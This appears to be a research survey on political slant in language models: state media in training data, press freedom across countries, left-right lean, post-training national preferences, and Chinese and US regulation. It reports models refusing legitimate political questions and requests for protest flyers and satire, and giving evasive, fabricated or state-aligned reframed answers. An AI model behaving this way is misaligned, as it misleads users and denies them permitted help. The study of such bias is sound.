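Correcting the judges' errors with human labels barely changed the results. In each company's pair of models, the larger one had the larger gap, and the researchers conclude that the gap grows with model size. Two pairs are weak evidence for a trend, especially since models differ in much more than size.

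Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when they answered in Chinese. The judges chose the Chinese answers as more favourable between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time. Waight and colleagues note that Chinese state media defend other authoritarian governments as well as China's own, which may explain this. They found that neither language was clearly more favourable to the United States or Britain across the four models. GPT-4o described the United States more favourably in Chinese than in English, so its Chinese answers may be somewhat more favourable about politics in general. Differences between countries are therefore more informative than any single country's distance from 50%.

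Few users ask a chatbot whether a parliament is a rubber stamp, so the researchers also examined real requests in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. They estimate that about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations opened with a request about Chinese politics. In roughly half of the political requests they read, the user wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay or a document for work. In about 30%, the user wanted information or an opinion. A slanted answer can therefore reach people who read the essay or document but never used the chatbot.

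The researchers tested models on 822 WildChat prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. They added 130 questions from Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu, two Chinese question-and-answer sites, because WildChat's users may not be typical. Every commercial model they tested was again more favourable in Chinese. So the difference also appears with questions the researchers did not write, although they still chose the subjects.

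These comparisons show that the answers differ by language, but not why. No outsider has a version of GPT or Claude trained without state media, so the evidence for a link to state media comes from the open corpus, the memorised phrases and the Llama experiment. The scripted articles used in the Llama experiment are only part of the text the Chinese state shapes, and they are more tightly controlled than most of the rest, so they may have a stronger effect than the broader mix of text in a commercial corpus.

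### Press freedom in 37 countries

If control of the media causes the difference, other countries with a controlled press should show it too. Waight and colleagues looked for countries that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Text in Turkmen, for example, should mostly reflect conditions in Turkmenistan, while Spanish text comes from many countries with different media. They also required that the language appear in Common Crawl and that GPT-4o translate it reasonably well. This left 37 countries, including Sweden, Japan, Vietnam and Turkmenistan.

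The researchers asked the four models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their politicians, once in English and once in the national language. Fortune (2026) gives the total as 6,051, which includes control questions about the United States and China. A country's score is the share of comparisons in which an LLM judge found the national-language answer more favourable than the English one. The researchers compared these scores with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

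The less free a country's press was, the more the models tended to favour that country in its own language. For countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed little difference between the languages, while the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the national language. The researchers suggest that competing news outlets may publish more negative stories because readers want them.

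This is a correlation, so something other than control of the media could explain it. People might write more warmly about their country in their own language out of patriotism, without government pressure. But if all countries were equally patriotic, the models should also favour Sweden in Swedish and Denmark in Danish, and the results for countries with a free press do not show this.

Some languages might simply produce more positive answers, so the researchers also asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. If Turkmen answers were positive about everything, they should also favour the United States. The link with press freedom generally disappeared in these control questions, although answers in the languages of countries with a less free press were somewhat more favourable to China.

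The pattern could also come from the English answers, for example if English text were unusually critical of countries with a controlled press. Waight and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 30% of the questions, replacing English first with Spanish and then with Chinese. The pattern remained, except for Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the baseline. It also remained with other measures of media freedom, which the researchers added because states differ in their capacity to regulate online content. The link was weaker when they used a government's technical capacity to censor the internet, which is understandable because a country such as Haiti can have little of that capacity and still have limited press freedom.

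Together these checks make a general effect of language unlikely, but they do not fully rule out patriotic writing as an explanation. Such writing may be more common in countries with less press freedom, and it would raise a country's own score without changing answers about the United States. The results also cannot separate the effect of text that governments added from the effect of criticism that they suppressed. China is the only country for which the researchers traced official wording into a training corpus and then tested its effect on a model.

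Questions about politicians showed much smaller differences than those about countries and institutions. The researchers attribute this partly to Claude's reluctance to judge political figures. The choice of politicians may also have contributed, because the questions for most countries covered two leading figures from the government and two from the opposition, whom a controlled press has no reason to praise.

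### Results for newer models

Peer review took almost a year and a half, and companies had largely retired the models in the study by the time it appeared in May 2026. The researchers therefore repeated the tests on models current that spring and published the results online. *Model Audit* repeats the comparison of Chinese and English answers for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Six judge models from different developers compared the answers, so the result depends less on the preferences of a single judge.

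Messing reports that newer models tend to favour China more than older ones do when answering in Chinese. Part of this increase may come from changes in the method. In the original study, the judges compared refusals like any other answer, and a refusal typically lost to a full one. The new tests leave out every question that the model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 22.5%, so their results cover a smaller and perhaps less sensitive set of questions. There is good evidence that the gap persists, but it is less certain that it has grown.

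Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss bias that is present in both. The judges favoured DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers to Chinese prompts about China only 59% of the time, but its English answers were already strongly favourable. In English, it described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", the government's own term.

*Cross-Model Audit*, another page on the project's website, compares models directly by ranking their answers within each language using a Bradley–Terry model. This gives each competitor a strength, s, based on its wins and losses. The probability that competitor i beats competitor j is sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ), so a competitor 40 times as strong as another should win about 40 of every 41 comparisons between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model.

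The gap between a model's answers in two languages measures only the slant that differs between them. Official text that makes the model's English answers more favourable to the government would reduce the gap, even though more users would see its effect. Companies could also remove the gap by translating every question into English before the model answers it, but Waight and colleagues point out that official text would still influence the model.

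The cross-country test also gave a similar result with newer models. Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language, with China added to the original 37 countries. At −1, the countries would lie exactly on a straight line, with more favourable answers where there is less press freedom. The correlation measures how consistent the pattern is, but not how much the answers change or why. *Cross-National Audit*, the page that presents these results, reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of these questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so the models did not all answer the same set.

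### Vaccination schedules

State media may be only one example of a wider effect. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it writes much of the text on a subject and uses consistent wording. They expect an even greater influence in a language that has few speakers outside the institution's country and little other training text. Childhood vaccination schedules meet several of these conditions, since health authorities write them, many websites repeat them, and each country publishes them in its own language.

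The researchers collected 1,128 recommended ages for vaccine doses from 59 countries. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, how many months old a child should be when receiving a particular dose. The question did not name the country, so the language was the only clue to which schedule applied.

The models most often gave the age recommended in the United States, from 64.8% of the time for Claude Opus to 77.8% for GPT-4. Many countries recommend the same ages, and in those cases it's impossible to tell from an answer whose schedule influenced it. The researchers therefore focused on the 487 doses for which a country's recommendation differs from the American one.

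For these doses, the models were more likely to give a country's recommendation when a larger share of the language's speakers lived there. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o would give the country's recommended age about 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and 16.8% of the time for a country with 98%. The models also mentioned the country's health ministry in some answers, although the question had not.

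This supports the idea that institutions other than state media can influence a model through the language they publish in. But the national influence was weak, since even at 98% GPT-4o would miss the country's own recommendation about five times in six. American recommendations had a much stronger influence, even in languages few Americans speak, so a parent who asks in their own language could get the American schedule without knowing it. This shows that text can spread between languages without a government trying to control the press.

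## The left–right slant of web text

Even where the government doesn't control the press, the people who write the most have the most influence on the text online, and a model can learn their opinions from it. Studies of political bias in English-language models mostly measure whether the models' answers lean left or right, and have generally found that they lean left. More recently, researchers have begun to look for the source of this lean in the training data.

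### Left- and right-leaning documents in training data

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose pretraining corpora do not overlap. It also covers two sets of post-training data for OLMo 3, one of example answers for fine-tuning and one of preference data, showing which of two answers people prefer.

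The corpora are too large to label in full, so the researchers drew random samples: 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus and 200,000 from each of the others, except the preference data, which they processed in full. They left out collections of code and mathematics and removed text that was not in English. Two mid-sized language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. The researchers told the models to judge slant by American politics. For example, the models were to treat "death tax" as right-leaning wording and "estate tax" as left-leaning. They were also to consider which party's positions the text supported and what it left out. If one model labelled a document left or right and the other labelled it neutral, the document got the political label.

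| Training text | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Between 94% and 98% of each sample was labeled neutral, which covered sports reports and cancer studies as well as politically centrist writing. The ratio of left- to right-leaning documents is highest in the fine-tuning data because only 523 of its roughly 145,000 documents lean right. This may be partly because developers include examples of treating people respectfully. In the fine-tuning data for the earlier OLMo 2, 1,466 documents supported civil rights, minority protections or gender equality, and 43 opposed them.

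The labelling models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the measured left-to-right ratio may be too low. On 2,923 American news articles that people had already rated, the models found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If they missed documents at the same rates in OLMo 3's main corpus, the true shares would be 3.84 / 0.59 = 6.5% left and 2.17 / 0.75 = 2.9% right, and the ratio would rise from 1.77 to 2.25. On 145 web documents, they found 89% of the right-leaning and 81% of the left-leaning ones, which would raise the ratio only to about 1.9.

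This correction covers only the documents the models missed. The models can also label neutral text as political. Because neutral text makes up 94% of the corpus, even rare mistakes of this kind would matter. If the models labelled 1% of neutral documents left and none right, the corrected ratio would fall from 2.25 to about 1.7. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that language models often label neutral news articles left-leaning. On the rated news articles, however, the mistakes of Ceron and colleagues' classifier were fairly even, with roughly 140 wrong "left" labels and 120 wrong "right" ones. The reported ratio is therefore probably too low, but the web documents in the second check included no neutral ones, so the size of the error is unknown.

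The researchers also counted pages from 94 popular American news outlets. In OLMo 3's main corpus, 84.6% of these pages came from left-leaning outlets. This supports the direction of the result, but 74 of the 94 outlets counted as left-leaning. An outlet got that label if it had more left-leaning than right-leaning articles, even if most of its articles were neutral.

### Eight policy issues and a correlation of 0.88

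Ceron and colleagues compared the training data with the models' answers by scoring both on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. For the training data, a language model labelled documents as supporting or opposing each policy, and the score was (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. In Falcon 2's corpus, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, a score of 0.59. On law and order, 705 supported tougher policies and 919 opposed them, a score of −0.13.

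To test the models, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, websites that match voters with parties. One statement was that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They put each statement to a model in 72 versions, 30 times each, and scored how consistently it agreed or disagreed, again from −1 to 1.

Across seven pairs of a model and a dataset, the correlation between a policy's support in the training data and the model's support for it averaged 0.88. But five of the seven pairs involve versions of OLMo 3. For Pythia, which gave many unusable answers, the correlation was 0.66, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so there may be no relationship. Falcon 2's correlation was 0.88, but with only eight issues, its interval is wide, from 0.46 to 0.98.

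Testing more issues would narrow these intervals but would not show that the data caused the answers. The four pretraining corpora have very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's answers will also match corpora it wasn't trained on. Falcon 2's answers correlate at 0.88 with its own corpus, which correlates at 0.956 with OLMo 3's main corpus. Together, these figures imply that Falcon 2's answers correlate with OLMo 3's corpus at 0.70 or more. The test therefore can't separate the effect of a model's own training data from that of opinions common across the English-language web. Those opinions could also reach a model through its post-training.

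Ceron and colleagues describe their result as an association. To establish a cause, researchers would have to change the political balance of the training text and retrain the model, much as Waight and colleagues did when they added Chinese news to Llama's training. But Ceron and colleagues also report that OLMo 3 already leaned in the same direction before post-training, which makes it less likely that post-training alone created the lean.

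### How chatbots answer political questions

In June 2026 *The Washington Post* asked six models political questions written by researchers and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. The share was 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always gave both sides. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments half the time. The result drew attention partly because President Trump had ordered that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools," as Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* notes.

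The newspaper had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, at the level of a ninth-grade pupil. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, removed these conditions step by step and measured how often the answers gave only left-leaning arguments:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
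| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No special instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule removed a question about whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, because few Republicans support that either.

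Much of the one-sidedness in the newspaper's test therefore came from its conditions. But an answer can present both sides and still favour one. Under the last set of conditions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers still showed some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. The true shares may be lower, because language models scored these answers, and in *PoliticsBench* such judges scored even a deliberately balanced text as left-leaning.

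Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had earlier asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the participants made 180,126 evaluations without knowing which model had written each answer. Both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). They saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in those of Elon Musk's xAI, which promotes its models as unbiased.

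A model's lean also depends on who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models the 500 survey questions that most divide American parties. The models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican", that share fell to 14–43%. Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less. The models' default answers seem to be tailored to a left-leaning audience. When the researchers asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, without describing the questioner, the models chose the Democratic option 75% of the time.

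Few users introduce themselves this way, but ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked the same election questions with this memory on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation, far less than in the experiment with stated identities.

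### Left and right outside the United States

A single left–right scale suits American politics unusually well. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combines surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries and compares each person's social and economic views. In the United States the correlation is 0.54, so someone who supports gay rights is also fairly likely to support redistribution. Across the 96 countries where the researchers could test this, the median is 0.01. In most of the world, then, a model's support for redistribution would not help a reader guess its position on social issues. The scale can also leave out a country's main dispute. Iraqis, for example, are more divided over democracy and religious authority than over the social and economic questions that make up the Western scale.

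Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring issues separately or by comparing models with local parties. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) had mostly small, older models vote on motions from three European parliaments. In the Netherlands, the models matched centre-left parties on economics but were closer to moderate or mildly traditional parties on social and cultural questions, a difference that a single score would have hidden.

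Even within one country, the slant a study finds depends on the task. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that 66 models leaned left on a Swiss election questionnaire. Eight leading models then voted on 48 Swiss referendums after reading the government's summary, and most agreed more with the centre and centre-right parties. The comparison isn't exact, because the questionnaire offered four answers and the referendums only two. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side 97.9% of the time, so it may have remembered some results. Grok approved only three proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at similar rates, which looks more like reluctance to change anything than a left or right position.

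For the 2026 Swedish election, researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), all but Grok usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics. This weakens the claim that the models are left-wing in general, since an answer that sounds left-leaning in Texas may be ordinary in Stockholm, but it does little to show how the models compare with American opinion.

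### Whether a left-leaning answer is wrong

An answer can be to the left of most voters and still be accurate. The LessWrong replication gives tariffs as an example. Evidence that they tend to do harm now supports the left-leaning side of an American argument, although Republicans used to cite it. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and argues that a left lean follows from the aims of alignment training, which tries to make models behave in line with human values. If so, companies could not remove the lean without giving up some of those aims.

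This defence is good for an answer about the effects of tariffs but weak for one about the death penalty. People can agree on how often courts execute the innocent and still disagree about what murderers deserve. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba produced an argument for abolishing the death penalty on the grounds that it gives nobody a second chance. Harrison notes that the answer mentioned neither victims' families nor whether executions deter crime.

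Readers' politics also affect what they regard as slanted. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that, before researchers told them anything about bias, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Republicans also saw a stronger slant than Democrats did in the study by Westwood and his colleagues. But the raters in that study did not know which company's model they were judging, so a company's reputation cannot easily explain their ratings. Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in the models of seven of the eight companies, even though that slant favoured their own side.

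Ratings like these cannot establish whether an answer is accurate. The three political scientists told Fox Business (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*) that they measure how users perceive the models' slant, not what the companies intend. Hall acknowledges that users may rate a false answer as neutral and a true one as slanted. The team chose many questions that depend on values, and planned to test questions with clear factual answers next, because people might perceive even a statement of fact as bias.

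## What developers and governments add after pretraining

The evidence so far points mainly to pretraining text as the source of political slant. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) argues that one kind of slant, a preference for some countries over others, comes from post-training instead. Developers can change a slant that they introduced in post-training, even by accident, but a slant from web text is hard to remove because governments and millions of people wrote that text. Governments can also require developers to restrict a model's answers, as China does.

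### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent compared seven base models with the chat models their developers had made from them through post-training. Four of the pairs came from China (Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Zhipu's GLM 4 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5), two from the United States (Meta's LLaMA 3 and Google's Gemma 4) and one from the French company Mistral.

The models read short accounts of conflicts between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A blames a navigation error, while B says the incursion was deliberate. The models had to choose which country acted more justifiably. The researchers used 28 pairs of countries, put each pair in both orders, and wrote the accounts in English, French and Chinese. They also asked which country acted less justifiably, and kept only the 31 of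 79 scenarios in which the models usually switched their answer to the other country. This removed scenarios in which models were mostly reacting to the wording or the order of the options.

The researchers used the probabilities that each model gave to "A" and "B" as its next token, rather than a written answer. They expressed the preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of one country's probability to the other's. A score of zero means no preference, and a score of x means odds of eˣ to 1, or a probability of eˣ / (1 + eˣ).

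In English, the Qwen base model scored −0.15 for China, which means odds of 0.86 to 1, or a 46% chance of choosing China. The chat model scored +2.91, which means odds of about 18 to 1, or 95%. The odds therefore rose about 21-fold. (The paper's abstract calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 is the final odds.) The other Chinese models changed much less:

| Model | Base model's score for China | Chat model's score for China |
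|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 (46%) | +2.91 (95%) |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 (44%) | +0.17 (54%) |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 (19%) | −0.10 (48%) |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 (38%) | −0.72 (33%) |

All three Western models moved away from China, so six of the seven families, all but Yi, shifted in the direction that Bladon and Bent associate with the developer's country or region. Qwen's preference for China was strongest against Japan and the United States, at more than +4.3, and weakest against Indonesia, at +0.78. The preference extended to invented countries, among which Qwen rated "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the preference by 56% on one form of the question and 36% on the other.

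### How strong this evidence is

Chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as six out of seven 12.5% of the time. A second test, which takes the size of each shift into account, gives a probability of 3.2%, but more than a third of the total shift comes from Qwen alone. GLM is a doubtful case because its base model behaved so unlike the others that the researchers suspect Zhipu had already given it some post-training. They leave it out when they describe base models as close to neutral, yet they count it among the six. Without GLM, the tally is five out of six, and chance would produce a split at least that lopsided 22% of the time.

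A shift towards the developer's side is also weaker evidence of national preference than it seems. A Western model that moves away from China counts as moving towards its developer's side, whether or not it favours its own country. Mistral's chat model was biased against France in English (−1.46, or 19%) and towards it in French (+0.45, or 61%). The researchers present this as the prompt language activating a preference for the developer's country. But Google's Gemma favoured France slightly more than Mistral did in French. Mistral's English score is also a poor baseline, because the model gave only 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers.

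A multiple-choice question might not reveal a base model's leaning, because the model has learned to continue text rather than take tests. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a preference that post-training creates from one that it only makes visible. They think the Qwen results suggest that post-training created the preference, since the base model gave almost all its probability to the two permitted answers and still showed no clear preference.

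A user who reads Qwen's written answers would see much less bias than the figure of 95% suggests. When the chat models could write an explanation before choosing, Qwen's choices averaged +0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1, which is almost even. It tended to choose whichever country was option B, writing that China's action seemed more justified when China was B and that Indonesia's did when Indonesia was B. The preference for China remained only in the probabilities Qwen assigned to the letters, where it had fallen to +0.84, or 70%.

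The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the scenarios left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen, where a Chinese developer has the most reason to intervene. The study is good evidence that post-training can change a model's preferences between countries, and that it changed Qwen's a lot, but weak evidence that developers generally push models towards their own country.

### How models describe political figures

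In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues gave 19 models a task closer to ordinary use. They asked each model to "tell me about" 3,991 political figures, in as many of the six official UN languages as it supported. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They also tagged each figure with the causes that person supported or opposed, such as environmentalism or free markets.

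How favourably the models described political figures varied with both the language they answered in and the developer's region. Western models were relatively positive about people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. Chinese models were particularly critical of figures known for opposing the Chinese state. The difference was greatest between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. In that comparison, the American models were more favourable mainly to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable mainly to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

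That comparison changes the language and the developer together, so it cannot show how much each contributes. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so two models could write similar descriptions and rate them differently. Differences between regions could come from pretraining as well as post-training, since developers also choose the pretraining text. Although the title of their paper suggests a cause, Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes.

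Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people associated with progressive causes. Among Chinese models, Baidu's was relatively favourable to China and Russia, while Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to the United States and Europe. The researchers think this is because Baidu serves the domestic market while Alibaba competes abroad. If so, national law cannot fully explain a model's political leanings, because both companies work under the same rules.

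### Refusals by Chinese models

Refusals are easier to trace to developers than tone is. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, in 2023 and 2025. They drew the topics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most of the models the full set of questions in 100 separate conversations.

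In Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when the researchers left out the refusals.

Some answers were completely inaccurate, meaning that they left out the key facts of a correct answer. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time and the GPT models between 6% and 10%. Baichuan and ChatGLM were within the GPT range, at about 8%, so not every Chinese model was worse on this measure. Pan and Xu found three patterns:

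- **Refutation.** The model disputes the question. When they asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China indicated he was an activist, and added that everyone should obey the law.
- **Avoidance.** The model leaves out the main point, as in the reply about internet censorship that did not mention the Great Firewall.
- **Fabrication.** The model invents something, as when it turned Liu Xiaobo into a Japanese scientist.

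Censored training data could explain some of this, particularly the fabrications, but Pan and Xu give three reasons to think that regulation matters too. First, the Chinese models refused less in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If the data were the main cause, the Chinese models should refuse far less in English, where information about these subjects is plentiful. Second, the Chinese models refused much less often on 30 less sensitive subjects, so they were not simply worse or more cautious in general. Third, ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect.

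Comparing subjects gives only limited evidence of whether developers blocked answers or the training data lacked them, because the subjects that companies have most reason to block are also the ones that censors have removed from the web. The form of the replies helps to distinguish the two explanations. A gap in the data should lead to vague or false answers, while an apology for being able to provide only "objective information" looks like something a developer taught the model to say. However, the researchers' list of refusal phrases included "I do not know", so they may have counted some replies caused by missing data as refusals.

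ChatGLM is weak evidence because it is one model and, as Pan and Xu point out, its academic origins may also explain its openness. They compared existing models, and Chinese and American companies differ in their data, customers and engineering as well as in the laws they obey. Nobody can observe how DeepSeek would answer if the same company had built it in another country. Pan and Xu therefore say that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

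### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. As Pan and Xu describe them, Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Under Article 17, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before releasing a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Companies must also use lawful training data, and screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal output. Article 21 provides for penalties under existing laws, including those on cybersecurity and data.

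The regulator enforces these rules. By its own count, 238 services completed the filing process in 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that another 48 did so in January and February 2026. The regulator also ran a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025. In June, it reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. Regulation can therefore affect a model through its training data as well as through post-training and filters.

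China has since added a national standard with basic safety requirements for generative AI, which took effect on 1 November 2025, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Separate rules for chatbots that behave like people took effect on 15 July 2026 and also prohibit certain content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Interim Measures* (2026).

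### From refusal to reframing

Users can at least see from a refusal that something is missing. Newer Chinese models may refuse less and repeat the official account more. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that accept images as well as text, seven of them Chinese. In most of the tests, the models described photographs, most of them politically sensitive. In others, the researchers only named the subject and asked the model to introduce it. LLM judges recorded refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning answers that advance the Chinese government's account. One model, for example, described a column of tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade".

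Four of the models were successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen:

| Model | Refusals | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The rise in framing is large and steady, but refusals went up again in the latest version. A change in Alibaba's political training is only one possible explanation, because the models differ in size and the last has a new architecture. Typical answers also became about four times as long, which leaves more room for an official phrase. The evidence for a change over time comes from one company.

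State-aligned framing is harder to recognise than refusal. Three human experts agreed closely about refusals but much less about framing, where they scored 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The LLM judges missed more than half of the framing that most of the experts saw, so the true rates of framing may be higher. One program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" found 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the state-aligned answers. Researchers who count only refusals, as many did in earlier studies, could conclude that Qwen had become more open.

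The models also gave state-aligned answers and refused more often when the researchers named a subject without showing a picture of it. State-aligned answers made up 36.5% of responses without a picture and 9.8% with one, while refusals made up 25% and 1.4%.

### What American rules require

The United States has no comparable list of political content that a public chatbot must avoid. An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for the language models that federal agencies buy. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma, so the order itself takes a side in an American political dispute. In December 2025 the White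 House budget office issued guidance on writing the two principles into contracts and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

The order does not directly govern what other customers receive, but a company that sells one model to everyone might train it to meet the government's terms, which would then affect all of its users.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a broader proposal, a policy statement about the accuracy of AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026), the agency believes that a company may break the law against deceptive practices if it steers a model towards aims that users did not request and would not reasonably expect. The agency's example is a developer that secretly distorts factual answers to correct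 what the developer sees as "historical injustices". A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently and persistently enough to change what users expect.

The FTC (2026) also says in the statement that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output to suit the state's ideology, and that federal rules override such a law where the two conflict. The comment period ended on 31 July 2026.

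Chinese law prohibits certain content whether or not users know about the restriction. The American proposal mainly targets concealment, and would let a developer sell an openly conservative or progressive model. But officials would still have to decide which answers are distorted, and on contested questions that decision can be partisan.

### Requests to criticise restrictive governments

Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the commission's worry about secret distortion speculative and contrasts it with the findings of the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which came out the same month. The board's report describes tests of ten models, eight of them American. The board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through a trust.

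In March 2026 the researchers asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive group and 14% of those about the permissive group. The results for eight of the ten models were:

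| Model | Refusals, permissive group | Refusals, restrictive group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

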